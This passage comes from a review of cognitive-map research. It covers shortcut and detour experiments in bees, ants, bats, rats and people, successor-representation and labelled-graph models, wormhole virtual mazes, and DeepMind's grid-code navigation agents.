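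In another experiment, the bees could see a row of bushes that ran towards the hive. The treated and untreated bees now set off in nearly the same direction (276° and 271°), and most of each group got home (10 of 12 and 7 of 8). With a conspicuous landmark in view, the bees didn't rely on the sun even at the start.

When the results came out, Dyer told Scientific American that they were good evidence against a form of vector addition tied to the sun, but he wasn't convinced that the bees had used a map. A few months later, he and 12 other researchers signed a reply, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014). They objected that Cheeseman's team had tested only one alternative to a map and ignored another, view matching.

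In view matching, an insect remembers the panorama it saw while facing its goal. From a new place, it turns until the scene differs as little as possible from that memory, then goes that way. The method needs no compass or clock, and it works over a wide area because distant trees look much the same from neighbouring places. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the site's skyline from satellite maps and photographs, at roughly a bee's resolution. They compared the views from two release points with the view from the feeder towards the hive, and in each case the best match pointed close to the hive.

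Both of those release points came from the experiment with the bushes. The reconstruction doesn't cover the flat field, which is a harder case for view matching. Cheung and colleagues rightly add that a flying bee sees the ground below, but they didn't show that the pattern of the ground would have been enough.

They also question whether the anaesthetic changed the bees' sense of direction, since it may only have erased the home vector. A delayed clock should have sent the treated bees in the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 bees in the flat field flew to the feeder first. If those bees were heading for the feeder by sight, the experiment doesn't rule out Cruse and Wehner's explanation either. This is a fair objection to the design, but it explains the results rather loosely. It allows each bee to have been guided towards the feeder, the route from feeder to hive or any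 dominant feature of the landscape, and these could fit many directions.

Cheeseman and colleagues answered that a map was still the best interpretation. In a later review, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, Menzel notes that bees switched from their first flight to searching in many different places, and maintains that structures on the ground guided them home. Bees could also use the same structures for view matching.

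The two sides disagree about what would count as proof. Cheeseman and colleagues accept that an animal has a metric map if it can set a course from an arbitrary place in familiar country to a goal it cannot perceive. Cheung and colleagues want results that no other known mechanism can explain, and would first analyse what the bees could see. Cheung and colleagues' standard is better because it guards against crediting an animal with a map it doesn't have. An experiment could meet it by measuring the views first, then releasing bees where the best visual match lies in a very different direction from the hive.

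### Ants and bees since then

Desert ants have now taken the same kind of shortcut as the simulated insect. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (2024), Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues had ants walk from their nest through plain metal channels to two feeders, one 4.5 m away and the other 5.7 m away in a direction 45° from the first. The channel walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible, which ants use as a compass. Each ant made ten training trips and could not walk directly between the feeders during training.

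For the test, the researchers removed the nearer feeder and opened a new channel through its position. The other feeder's position was 4.1 m along this channel in one direction. Ants search such a channel by running back and forth. Forty of the 60 ants went towards the other feeder's position before first turning round, and their searches gradually shifted that way. Of 17 ants that knew only the nearer feeder, eight first turned on one side and nine on the other.

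The ants' errors are even better evidence of how they did it. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, so Voegeli and colleagues could calculate where each ant should have believed the second feeder to be. The ants' searches peaked nearer to those mistaken positions than to the true one.

Voegeli and colleagues call this the first demonstration that an insect can take a novel shortcut using path integration alone. The result also weakens the evidence from later radar work on bees. A honeybee returning from a food source performs a waggle dance to signal the food's direction and distance to its nestmates. *Navigation outside of the box* describes bees that knew one feeder from experience and another from a dance, and flew flexibly between the two. But a bee can do this the same way as the ants, by treating the dance as a reference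 vector.

Releasing an outbound insect at a known food site, the test described by Cruse and Wehner, would distinguish between the explanations. It resembles Gould's 1986 experiment but would control landmarks better. According to Voegeli and colleagues, nobody has yet done it under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees, although preliminary trials with desert ants gave negative results.

Some work on bumblebees suggests that insects may be capable of more than the simulation allows. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) clipped bumblebees' wings so that the bees had to walk through an arena lit from above with polarised light, which bees use as a compass. The researchers trapped bees at the feeder and turned the light by 90°, and in other trials moved the bees by hand. According to Voegeli and colleagues, the team concluded that bees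 can calculate with two stored vectors. Voegeli's team prefers the simpler account, in which an ant compares a stored vector only with its current position.

*Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* reports another experiment, in Berlin, in which researchers caught honeybees leaving the hive and sent them through tunnels that turned their course by 45° to either side before they could fly on. A bee that kept track of its movements in the tunnel could correct its course by path integration, so the detour tests vector memory, not whether bees have a map.

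### Fruit bats followed from their first flight

Egyptian fruit bats fly long distances at night to particular fruit trees. In 2011 Asaf Tsoar and colleagues released bats in unfamiliar desert, some inside a deep crater and others at its edge. Those released inside were disoriented at first, while those at the edge could see distant landmarks and headed home more directly. Dyer's bees and Gould's differed in a similar way. In 2020 Sivan Toledo and colleagues tracked wild bats over several years and reported frequent shortcuts, but if an animal is already experienced when tracking begins, the data cannot show which routes it already knows.

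Lee Harten and colleagues, also in 2020, solved this problem by fitting GPS devices to 22 young bats before the animals first left their roost, then recording every foraging flight for several months (Miller, 2021, *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*). If a bat flew straight from one tree to another along a line missing from its record, the route was new. They found many such flights. Miller considers novelty the hardest criterion for earlier claims about shortcuts to meet.

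Many of the shortcuts neither began nor ended at the roost, which Miller takes as a sign that the bats probably weren't using path integration. This is weak evidence, because the desert ants had only path integration and also took a shortcut that neither began nor ended at their nest. A bat that has kept track of its position since leaving the roost could fly from one tree to another in the same way. Harten's team also saw bats return directly from places outside their usual range, and path integration could explain those flights too.

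Moving the bats is a better control for path integration. When the researchers released bats in places they had never visited, the bats frequently flew home in straight lines. They could still have used a beacon, something visible at or near the goal. To find out what the bats could have seen, Harten's team used a drone to photograph the panorama at several points along their routes, from the heights they commonly reached. Miller still thinks the bats may have used distant beacons for some flights. Path integration and beacons could therefore explain different results, but they could explain all of them only if bats switched between the two. Miller finds the data compelling and describes the bats' representation of their range as "complex, detailed, and flexible."

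Photographs can't rule out smell, which could lead a bat upwind to ripe fruit. Smell could also tell a bat which kind of tree to visit but not where it stands, so the bat would still need to remember the location. Lourie, Shamay and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre*, put bats smeared with fruit into a roost to test whether others could learn from them what was ripe and then find the trees from memory.

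Miller's main reservation about the question is that a shortcut sets a lower limit on how complex an animal's representation must be, but reveals little about how the animal built it or what is in it. He would rather use Harten's data to study how the maps develop. The young bats' ranges seemed to stay the same size for long periods and then grow suddenly on nights of exploration, and he knows of no comparable data for any other vertebrate.

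Species also differ in how flexibly they travel, which a simple yes-or-no answer would leave out. *Wild cognition* contrasts fruit bats and elephants, which take new routes through areas they know well, with baboons and capuchin monkeys, which keep to a network of established routes. The same animal may also do both. Miller cites work in which elephants travelled flexibly in the core of their range and kept to fixed routes at its edge.

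### Can stored vectors replace a map?

The simulated insect can combine a stored vector only with its current position. *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* (Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2021) proposes that rats and pigeons can also combine stored vectors with one another. It argues that this process, called higher-order path integration, explains how the animals take new routes without a map.

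Their rule is that an animal can join two vectors if one ends where the other begins. Suppose a rat has travelled from D to B and, on another occasion, from B to C. It adds the two stored vectors to get a vector from D to C, a trip it has never made. It can store that result and combine it again. The idea comes from conditioning experiments in which an animal learns to connect a light with a bell, and the bell with food, and then responds to the light as if it signalled food.

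Bouchekioua and colleagues set a strict standard for evidence. They reject an experiment in which 15 of 20 rats took the correct new path between two boxes, because the rats could have walked between those boxes by the old alleys, and because training had already rewarded the correct turn. They accept only three studies. In two of them, pigeons learned where a first landmark stood relative to a second, and where food lay relative to the second. When the pigeons then saw only the first landmark, they searched at the location given by combining the two relations.

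The remaining study, by Roberts, Cruz and Tremblay in 2007, used rats in an enclosed cross-shaped maze with a distinctive box at the end of each arm. The rats travelled between boxes A, B and D while C was closed. Later, one group travelled from B to C. The experimenters then fed the rats in C, moved them to D, closed the old arms and opened two new alleys round the outside. Only the rats that had travelled from B to C chose the alley leading to C. They had never gone from D to C, so they could not have stored that vector directly.

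This performance goes beyond that of Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect, which could not use its vectors properly when released at a known place. An animal with higher-order path integration could recognise the place, retrieve the vectors attached to it and set a course. It would therefore pass the release test that was supposed to reveal a map.

If every stored vector is accurate, the vectors are equivalent to a metric map for any set of places they connect. With one place as the origin, the sum of the vectors leading to each other place gives that place's coordinates. Subtracting one place's coordinates from another's then gives the vector between them.

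Because real memories contain errors, a rat that joins stored vectors can behave differently from one that uses a metric map. Suppose a rat has stored D to B as 10 m east and B to C as 10 m north. Joining these vectors puts C 10 m east and 10 m north of D. Suppose it has also stored D to A as 10 m north and A to C, wrongly, as 12 m east. Joining these puts C 12 m east and 10 m north of D. The rule for joining vectors doesn't require the two answers to agree, so the rat's heading could depend on which intermediate place it thought of, whereas a metric map gives C only one position.

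Higher-order path integration is therefore best described as a labelled graph. The definition of a cognitive map used here includes graphs that yield new routes, so the claim to have explained shortcuts without a cognitive map holds only under a narrower definition. Bouchekioua and colleagues come close to granting this when they acknowledge that their model fits Charles Gallistel's definition. Gallistel, who co-wrote the clock-shift paper, counts any process that produces detours and novel shortcuts as a cognitive map.

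The experiment that Bouchekioua and colleagues propose would not settle the matter either. A rat at A would choose between new paths to B, to C and to an unfamiliar box. A rat using higher-order path integration should go to C, while they expect a rat with a cognitive map to choose at random. But they mean a map made only of place cells, brain cells that are each active at a particular spot, and such a map would contain nothing about alleys the rat has never entered. A rat with a metric map of the boxes would also go to C.

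Starting the animal somewhere between its known places would be more informative. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, a study of a simulated insect brain, suggests that to have a map there, the animal would have to be able to work out its coordinates from what it sees and predict what it should see from its coordinates. A set of vectors attached to a few recognisable places allows neither on the ground in between. The other way to distinguish a map from a set of vectors is to train subjects in a space whose distances and angles cannot all fit on one map.

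## Rats and people in rebuilt and impossible mazes

An animal could find its way by remembering which places tend to follow which, without a list of turns or a metric map. The successor representation, which comes from reinforcement learning, makes this idea precise. It lies between two better-known methods that behave very differently when a maze changes.

### Model-free, model-based and successor agents

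A model-free agent stores an estimate of the reward it can expect after taking each action at each place. At every junction it takes the action with the highest estimate. It adjusts these estimates after each step but stores nothing about where an action leads. Researchers often use model-free learning to explain habits.

A model-based agent stores which places connect and where the reward is. Before it moves, it searches the possible routes and picks the shortest. It can reroute as soon as it learns that the maze has changed, but the search takes a lot of computation in a place as large as a city.

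A successor agent stores its table of expected future visits, M, with one row for each starting place and one column for each place visited. To calculate it, we need two things. The first is the table T, in which the entry for row *s* and column *s*′ is the probability that the agent's next step from *s* takes it to *s*′. These probabilities depend on the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing steps. The other is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A visit *t* steps ahead counts as γ to the power *t*. Then

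M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the agent's current visit, T gives the chances of being at each place after one step, T² after two steps, and so on. Multiplying the long sum by (I − γT) cancels every term except I, which gives the short form. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* uses this short form to simulate a random walk in a cross-shaped maze.

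The agent stores rewards separately, in a column R with one entry for each place. Multiplying the two gives the value of each place, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there:

V = MR

To choose a step, the agent compares the values of the neighbouring places and moves to the highest.

### A maze with five places

Suppose a short route runs from the start S through A to the goal G, and a long route runs from S through B and C to G. The agent explores by choosing at random between the two paths at each place, and it keeps walking after it reaches G. The two routes form a ring, so with γ = 0.9 the table M contains only three different numbers: 2.79 for the place the agent is in, 1.98 for each neighbouring place and 1.62 for each place two steps away.

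With a reward of 1 at G, the value of A is 1.98 and the value of B is 1.62, so the agent goes from S to A and then to G. As a check, the value of A should be 0.9 times the average value of its neighbours, S and G, and 0.9 × (1.62 + 2.79)/2 is 1.98.

If the reward moves to C, only R changes, so once the agent knows where the reward is, it can calculate new values without more practice. B is now worth 1.98 and A 1.62, so the agent goes to B. A model-free agent would still go to A, because its stored values are based on the old reward. Since M can form before there is any reward, a successor agent can also show latent learning, as Tolman and Honzik's rats did.

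Next, the reward is moved back to G and the path between A and G is blocked. M still contains the visits to G that used to follow A, so the agent walks to A, finds the path closed, returns to S and sets off for A again.

M changes only as the agent walks. After each step from *s* to *s*′, the agent makes a new estimate of row *s* (one visit to *s* itself, plus 0.9 times row *s*′) and moves the old row part of the way towards it. If each update moves the row halfway, the value of A falls to 1.76 after one failed trip and to just under the value of B after two, so the agent takes the long route on its third attempt. If each update moves the row a tenth of the way, the agent makes 12 failed trips before taking the long route. A model-based agent makes only one, because it replans as soon as it sees the block.

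| Situation | Value of A | Value of B | Choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at G, both routes open | 1.98 | 1.62 | A, the short route |
| Reward moved to C | 1.62 | 1.98 | B, correctly |
| A–G blocked, old M | 1.98 | 1.62 | A, towards the block |
| A–G blocked, M relearned by random exploration | 0.73 | 1.07 | B, correctly |

### Rats, people and algorithms in the same maze

In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats and 18 people in a maze that the experimenters could rebuild, to find out which of these agents mammals resemble. The rats ran on a raised floor 2 m across, made of 100 square tiles, and the people explored a virtual copy through a headset. All of them first learned to reach one unmarked tile with the whole floor in place. The experimenters then removed tiles to leave gaps that neither rats nor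 people could cross.

Each subject was tested on 25 layouts in the same order, with ten trials per layout and a different starting place each time. They had 45 seconds to reach the goal, which stayed in the same position relative to a black curtain along one side of the maze. The curtain was the only cue to direction. The experimenters turned the curtain and the goal together between the rats' sessions so that cues elsewhere in the room couldn't help, and they rubbed chocolate milk into every tile's food well to hide the smell of the reward. In the virtual version, fog hid the gaps until a person was next to them.

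Both species coped well, and on some layouts took nearly the best route on the first attempt. People reached the goal more often overall, though rats did better on three of the 25 layouts. In a simulated version, model-free agents tended to stay near the barrier that blocked their old route. Successor agents made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials.

De Cothi and colleagues compared the subjects with the agents in two main ways. They first made each agent follow a subject's actual path and update its memory along the way. At every step, they calculated how likely the agent would have been to make the subject's next move. The successor agent matched the subjects best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free agent matched worst overall in both species.

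De Cothi and colleagues also trained agents on each subject's earlier paths and then let the agents choose their own routes through the next layout. The successor agents' routes were again closest overall to those of rats and people, but during the first five trials on a layout, people's routes were closer to the model-based agent's. They suggest that people plan at first and later save effort by relying on what they have learned. However, the starting places also required longer and more winding routes as the trials went on, so people may have stopped resembling the model-based agent because the routes got harder, not because they knew the layout better.

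The agents compared with the successor agent were also rather extreme. The model-based agent remembered every gap it had met, always found the shortest route its memory allowed, and was given its exact position. A planner that forgot some of the gaps, or was unsure of its position, might also gradually return towards an old route. De Cothi and colleagues tested neither such a planner nor a labelled graph. Their results are strong evidence against pure habit and perfect planning, but weaker evidence that rats and people store anything like M.

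Evidence from rats' brains is also mixed. Some theorists think place cells encode a successor representation, which implies that blocking a doorway should change their activity. De Cothi and colleagues cite recordings from a four-room maze in which blocking doorways hardly changed it. They also cite evidence that when place cells "replay" possible paths in rapid sequence, the paths follow the new layout, which looks more like model-based planning. An animal could both use a successor representation and plan, because M contains information about which places connect, and a planner could search it.

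### A maze that no map can fit

The successor representation stores no distances or angles, so a successor agent could learn a maze with impossible geometry as easily as an ordinary one. A labelled graph could also represent such a maze, but a metric map could not. In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues used this difference to test what people learn.

People wearing headsets walked around a hall while seeing a virtual hedge maze about 11 m across. Corridors led from a home point to eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase, which came into view one at a time. One version of the maze had two "wormholes". When someone crossed an invisible line in the corridor, the program turned the maze by 90° and moved them 6 m or 10 m to another part of it. The views on either side matched, so the person saw no jump and kept walking.

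In a simplified example, the cactus is 6 m north of home and the bookcase is 6 m east of home. On a flat map, the cactus must be about 8.5 m north-west of the bookcase. But someone who walks 6 m north from the bookcase, through the wormhole, also arrives at the cactus. The three places therefore form a triangle with three 6 m sides and two right angles, which no flat map can contain. A labelled graph can store all these measurements.

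Warren and colleagues analysed 39 people, 20 in the wormhole maze and 19 in the same maze without wormholes. After exploring freely, everyone practised walking from home to each of the eight objects along corridors without wormholes, which gave them enough information to place all the objects correctly on a map. Both groups learned about equally fast, needing 1.77 tries per object in the wormhole maze and 1.61 in the ordinary one. Afterwards, nobody reported noticing anything odd about the space.

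Half of each group then had to find routes between objects inside the maze. For pairs of objects near the wormholes, people in the wormhole maze took the wormhole route on 84% of trials, while people in the ordinary maze took the corresponding route on 28%. The wormhole route shortened the average path from 12.3 m to 6.4 m.

A preference for shorter paths could mean that people were counting junctions, which needs only an unlabelled graph. But Chrastil and Warren's earlier hedge-maze study found that people typically took the shortest path in metres when the alternatives had the same number of connections. The routes and detours they took most often were ones they hadn't travelled while learning the maze. People therefore seem to know roughly how long the connections are and to combine them in new ways.

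The remaining participants took shortcuts. When they reached the starting object, the hedges and all the other objects vanished, and they walked to where they remembered the target being. In the ordinary maze, their average heading was only 4° off. In the wormhole maze, it was 37° off, towards where the target would be if they had reached it through the wormhole. A person who relied entirely on the wormhole path would have been 45° off. Individual headings had a scatter of about 30° in both groups, but the wormholes shifted the average.

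Trips in opposite directions gave a further check. If each object has one position on a map, the heading from the cactus to the bookcase should be opposite to the heading back. In the ordinary maze, the two headings missed being opposite by 9° on average. The error rose to 75° in the wormhole maze, close to the 90° that a labelled graph predicts.

In another experiment, 11 people walked to the target and to objects on either side of it. Their headings to the target were off by 42° towards the wormhole location, but their headings to its neighbours didn't shift with it. In 66% of cases, people put the target on the wrong side of a neighbour. Stretching a correct map like a sheet of rubber would have kept the objects in order.

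### Why Warren and colleagues infer a labelled graph

An unlabelled graph contains no directions, so it predicts that people's shortcuts across bare ground would scatter in all directions, which they didn't. An accurate metric map predicts that people would head towards the positions they had learned from home. A labelled graph predicts the headings people took, if they added up the remembered lengths and turns along the shortest known path, which went through the wormhole.

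Warren and colleagues also explain why nobody noticed the wormholes. Someone who comes out of one and sees the cactus recognises where they are and resets their path integration, without comparing the cactus's new position with the old one. Other work that Warren and colleagues cite suggests that people learn the lengths and angles mainly by walking. People who learned a maze only by sight could find routes and detours, but their shortcuts were barely better than chance.

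Statistically, the shortcuts favoured the labelled graph over the metric map by more than 100 to 1. But the metric map in that comparison had every object in its true place, and defenders of metric maps had already accepted that people's maps could be wrong.

### The reply from defenders of metric maps

Warren and colleagues did consider a distorted map, but argued that a person who averaged the cactus's two positions would head halfway between them. People went 83% of the way to the wormhole location in one experiment and 94% in the other. Baumann and Mallot replied that a mapmaker would fit all the remembered lengths and turns together, and wouldn't have to average positions in the room. The resulting map might match the room badly but still be consistent.

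To make such a map, Baumann and Mallot first built a labelled graph of the maze, with correct local measurements everywhere, including the passages through the wormholes. They then placed its points on a plane and moved them until the distances and angles between them matched the labels as closely as possible. The cactus has only one position in the resulting map, but the map is so twisted that a straight line from the bookcase to the cactus can still leave the bookcase in roughly the direction people chose.

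The map predicted people's headings about as well as the graph did. Its average error was 15° in the first experiment, where the graph's was 12°, and 2° in the other, where the graph's was 6°. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are good evidence against the claim that only a labelled graph can explain the shortcuts.

Baumann and Mallot go further and argue that the map is the better model because it is simpler. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower the better a model fits the data but includes a penalty for each adjustable number. On the first experiment, the map scored 222 and the graph 406, where lower is better. But with ten participants, the penalty for the graph's 80 additional numbers is 80 × ln 10, or about 184, which is the entire difference. The scores are therefore almost no evidence of which model fits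 people better.

The penalty is hard to justify here, and the fairest reading is that the comparison favors neither the graph nor the map. Baumann and Mallot took the graph's labels from the maze, not from people's shortcuts, and needed the same labels to calculate the map. Their procedure also produced two maps, and they used the one that fitted people's headings better, even though it fitted the labels worse.

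Later experiments are consistent with the graph account. *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments* (Glennerster, 2020) compared a distorted map with a model that also let different regions rotate independently. The model with rotating regions, which is no longer a metric map, best fitted people's pointing in a wormhole maze. *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge* (Ericson and Warren, 2020) tested four accounts in three virtual hedge mazes and again supported a graph with approximate local distances and angles.

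The best recent evidence for the other side comes from *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026). Half of the 64 participants explored two neighbouring virtual rooms that were too wide for the space containing them, so the rooms overlapped by a metre. Again, nobody reported noticing. The four objects in each room formed a rectangle with a width-to-depth ratio of 1.31, but when people arranged the objects on an overhead picture of the floor, their rectangles had a ratio of 0.95. People who had explored ordinary rooms, where 0.95 was the correct ratio, arranged the objects the same way.

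People seem to have mentally squeezed the two rooms until both fitted the building, as someone making a consistent map must. A labelled graph could have kept each room at its experienced shape. They also took longer to find objects during training (10.1 seconds per trial against 8.8). Warren and colleagues had predicted that people who build metric maps would find an impossible maze harder to learn, but their own participants didn't find it harder.

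But the picture of the floor may have encouraged people to make the rooms fit. McAvan and McNamara also asked people to imagine standing at one object, facing another, and to point to a third. The overlap reversed the directions between objects in some sets. For those sets, someone using a consistent map without the overlap should have been wrong by about 180°. The average error was 82°, close to the 90° that random pointing would give. So people didn't represent the overlap correctly, but they may not have had a consistent map either.

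The two results may also apply to different kinds of space. Warren and colleagues limit their claim to places that people see one at a time and connect by walking. They accept that people may use a single frame of reference to remember objects they see together. In McAvan and McNamara's rooms, people could see several objects at once.

People may change how they choose routes as a maze gets more complicated. According to McAvan and McNamara's summary of *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, the shortest distance best predicted people's choices in an ordinary maze. In mazes with wormholes, past rewards predicted their choices better, and people relied on previously rewarded choices more with three wormholes than with one. Relying on past rewards is closer to model-free learning than to using any kind of map.

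### Which changes separate the accounts

The table assumes that the successor agent updates M only by walking, and that the other two can plan over the paths they know.

| Change | Successor representation | Labelled graph | Metric map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moves to another known place | Adapts at once | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |
| Known route closes | Keeps returning to the block until it relearns | Plans a new route after seeing the block | Plans a new route after seeing the block |
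| Direct path opens across unfamiliar ground | Has no values for the new places | Heads roughly towards the goal | Heads towards the goal's mapped position |
| Maze has impossible geometry | Learns the routes, but has no heading for a shortcut across bare ground | Heading follows the remembered path, including any wormhole | Heading depends on how the map is distorted |

Moving the reward is a good test for habit, but it doesn't distinguish between the other accounts. Blocking a route separates a successor agent from a planner only if researchers look at the first few attempts, since both eventually find a way around the block. Blocking a route, like any detour test, also can't distinguish a labelled graph from a metric map.

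A new path distinguishes the successor representation from the other two only if it runs through places the agent has never visited. If a door opened directly from S to G in the five-place maze, the successor agent could step straight to a place worth 2.79, so it would take the shortcut immediately. An experimenter might mistake this for evidence of a map. If the door opened onto an unexplored corridor instead, the agent would have no stored value for the corridor and no reason to enter it.

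The wormhole results rule out an accurate metric map but not a sufficiently distorted one. A better test would change what people know about one part of a maze and look for effects elsewhere. For example, experimenters could lengthen one corridor after people had learned the maze, let them walk only that corridor again, and then ask for shortcuts between places whose usual route doesn't include it. Those shortcuts should change only if people fit their measurements into a single map, as Baumann and Mallot propose. Because individual headings scatter by 30°, the experiment would need a large change in length and many trials to detect a change in the shortcuts.

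## Reinforcement learning agents given newly opened doors

Researchers can ensure that a route is new to a simulated agent by keeping a door shut throughout training. Banino, Barry and colleagues did this in a shortcut test in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), and also tested their agents in a version of Tolman's sunburst maze.

Banino and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, wanted to see whether a code similar to that of the brain's grid cells would help an artificial agent work out the direct line to a remembered goal. A grid cell is a brain cell that is active at many spots, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Some neuroscientists think animals use these cells for the same purpose.

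### A network that tracks its position

The researchers first trained a network to do path integration. The network received the starting position of a simulated rat wandering around a 2.2 m square, and then only the rat's speed and turning. At every step, training compared the network's output with the correct activity of 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells. After training, the network's estimate of the rat's position was off by an average of 16 cm at the end of a 15-second walk, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

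The network had a layer of 512 units just before its output. When Banino and colleagues plotted where each unit was active, 129 units (25%) showed a grid-like pattern. They retrained the network 100 times, and the share averaged 23%. Grid-like units appeared only when training used a method such as dropout, which switches off a random half of the layer at each step.

A repeating pattern is useful because an agent can subtract its position from the goal's to find the displacement between them, without using any information about walls, doors or corridors. Suppose an agent on a straight line has one set of units whose activity repeats every 3 m and another whose activity repeats every 4 m. The agent is at 2 m, which is 2 m into a cycle of both sets. The goal is at 7 m, which is 1 m into a 3 m cycle and 3 m into a 4 m cycle. Subtracting the agent's values from the goal's gives −1 m in the first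 set, which is the same as 2 m in a 3 m cycle, and 1 m in the second. The only displacement within 6 m in either direction that fits both results is 5 m forward.

### An agent with two position codes

Banino and colleagues then put this network into an agent that moved through 3D virtual mazes. A visual module learned to estimate the agent's place and heading from the camera image. It passed these estimates to the position network about 5% of the time, which let the agent correct its drift and work out where it was after the experimenters moved it.

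A separate policy network chose the actions and learned by reinforcement, earning 10 points each time the agent reached the goal. Besides the image, it received two "grid codes", which were copies of the activity in the layer with the grid-like units. One was the current activity and the other was from the last time the agent had reached the goal. The designers therefore gave the policy network both positions it needed for the subtraction, but it had to learn how to use them.

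An intervention showed that the agent did learn to use them. In an open square arena with an unmarked goal, Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal code with the code from a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although the goal was not there. Agents trained without a goal code averaged 123 points in this arena, compared with 289 for the full agent.

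They compared the full agent mainly with two others. One had the same kind of camera input but no position codes. The other, the place-cell agent, received its true position and heading, both current and from its last visit to the goal. Simulated place cells, each active only within a small area, encoded this information.

| Average score | Grid-code agent | Place-cell agent | Camera-only agent |
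|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena | 289 | 238 | 112 |
| Rooms with changing doors | 284 | 91 | 49 |
| Sunburst maze | 124 | 61 | 60 |

In the rooms with changing doors, each episode had a new layout, and doors opened and closed at random whenever the agent reached the goal. A professional game player averaged 240.5 there, fewer points than the grid-code agent. But the player had practised for only ten 90-second episodes, while the agents had trained for the equivalent of about 190 days at the game's normal speed.

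### The two shortcut tests

This version of the sunburst maze had five parallel corridors between the start and the goal, each with a door at the near end. At first only door 5, at one side, was open. After the agent reached the goal that way, the experimenters opened all the doors and moved the agent back to the start, facing the same way as before. The agents had trained in the rooms with changing doors, and their weights stayed fixed during the test. The grid-code agent preferred the doors that led most directly to the goal, and reached it about twice as often as the other two agents.

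The double E-maze had a central room with three corridors on each side, and the goal was at the bottom left or bottom right. Throughout training, the corridor with the shortest route to the goal was closed at both ends, so no agent could enter it or see inside. Only one of the other two corridors on each side was open at a time. The grid-code and place-cell agents did about equally well in training. In the test, all the corridors opened after the agent had reached the goal once. The grid-code agent then took the corridor it had never entered, while the other two agents kept taking longer routes.

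The double E-maze rules out a familiar route as the explanation more firmly than any of the animal experiments could. Recognising a landmark from a new angle doesn't seem to be enough to explain why an agent takes the shortcut either, because the camera-only agent saw the same maze and ignored the shortcut. The place-cell agent's failure is more informative because that agent had exact positions. According to Banino and colleagues, place cells can support direct routes only over distances up to the size of the largest area in which a cell is active. If two places share no active cells, comparing their codes shows that they differ but not which way to go from one to the other.

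### A vector is not a floor plan

The agent was designed to use path integration, but path integration alone can't explain the result. The experimenters moved the agent after every visit to the goal, so it had to recognise its new position before it could set a course. Cruse and Wehner's simulated insect would fail at this step. Banino's agent represents its own position and the goal's in one coordinate system.

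However, the agent could choose the right door in either maze knowing only its own position and the goal's, by heading towards the goal and going through any open door on that side. Training in rooms with changing doors probably encouraged a heuristic like this, though it also made the agent less likely to fail just because open doors were unfamiliar. The sunburst result therefore shows that the agent had a useful sense of direction, but not that it knew how the corridors were connected.

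Banino and colleagues mostly claim no more than this. They describe the shortcuts as vector-based navigation, and Banino gave Nautilus the same explanation for the agent's preference for a newly opened door. They also think the agent combines its vector with a strategy for getting around barriers, which would help explain its high score in the rooms with changing doors. The policy network has a memory, so it could retain some information about walls and doors within an episode, but neither shortcut test measures this.

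Another of their results suggests that the vector dominates. The policy network also estimates how much reward it can expect from each place. In an example maze larger than any used in training, these estimates roughly followed the straight-line distance to the goal. An agent that planned through the doors should have valued places by walking distance, which can be much longer than the straight-line distance when a wall is in the way.

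A test with a dead end would distinguish the two possibilities better. Experimenters could let the agent explore a corridor that points toward the goal but doesn't reach it, then return the agent to the start and let it choose between that corridor and a longer one that does. An agent that followed only its vector to the goal would enter the dead end again, while one that had stored how the corridors connect would take the longer one. Startled mice chose correctly in a similar test, but Banino and colleagues don't report such a test for their agents.

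### Did the grid-like units matter?

DeepMind's researchers also tested the agent with parts of its stored goal code switched off. For this experiment, they trained it with a changing 20% of the code missing so that it would tolerate some damage. The agent's average score was 126.1 when they silenced the quarter of the code's units with the most grid-like activity, and 152.5 when they silenced a random quarter. It was 151.7 when they silenced units that were active in several patches but not in a regular grid.

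In its public account of the work, DeepMind called grid-like representations "critical" for vector-based navigation and cited the silencing experiment as an example. The evidence that they are critical is mixed. Removing the whole goal code severely impaired the agent, but so would removing any code that told it where the goal was. The extra harm from silencing the grid-like units was 0.38 standard deviations, which the paper's supplement calls "relatively mild". The supplement suggests that training with missing units had made the agent more robust than an injured animal would be.

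The comparison may also have been slightly unfair. Banino and colleagues spared strongly direction-sensitive units when they silenced the other groups, but they don't mention doing the same for the grid-like group. They also report the silencing results for the open arena, not the shortcut mazes. The goal code probably guided the shortcuts, but there is no direct evidence that its grid-like units contributed more than its other units.

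### The dispute over where the grids came from

A better-known criticism concerns the first stage of training. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the idea that learning to path integrate produces grid cells. They found that recurrent networks trained on this task almost always learned it but almost never developed grid-like units. They attributed the exceptions to training targets that researchers had chosen and finely tuned to produce grids, and added that the resulting units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

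The choice of target matters because the network has to reproduce it at every position. A simulated place cell can be active in one smooth patch, or active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. The second target varies most strongly over one distance, which makes the network more likely to develop patterns that repeat with that spacing.

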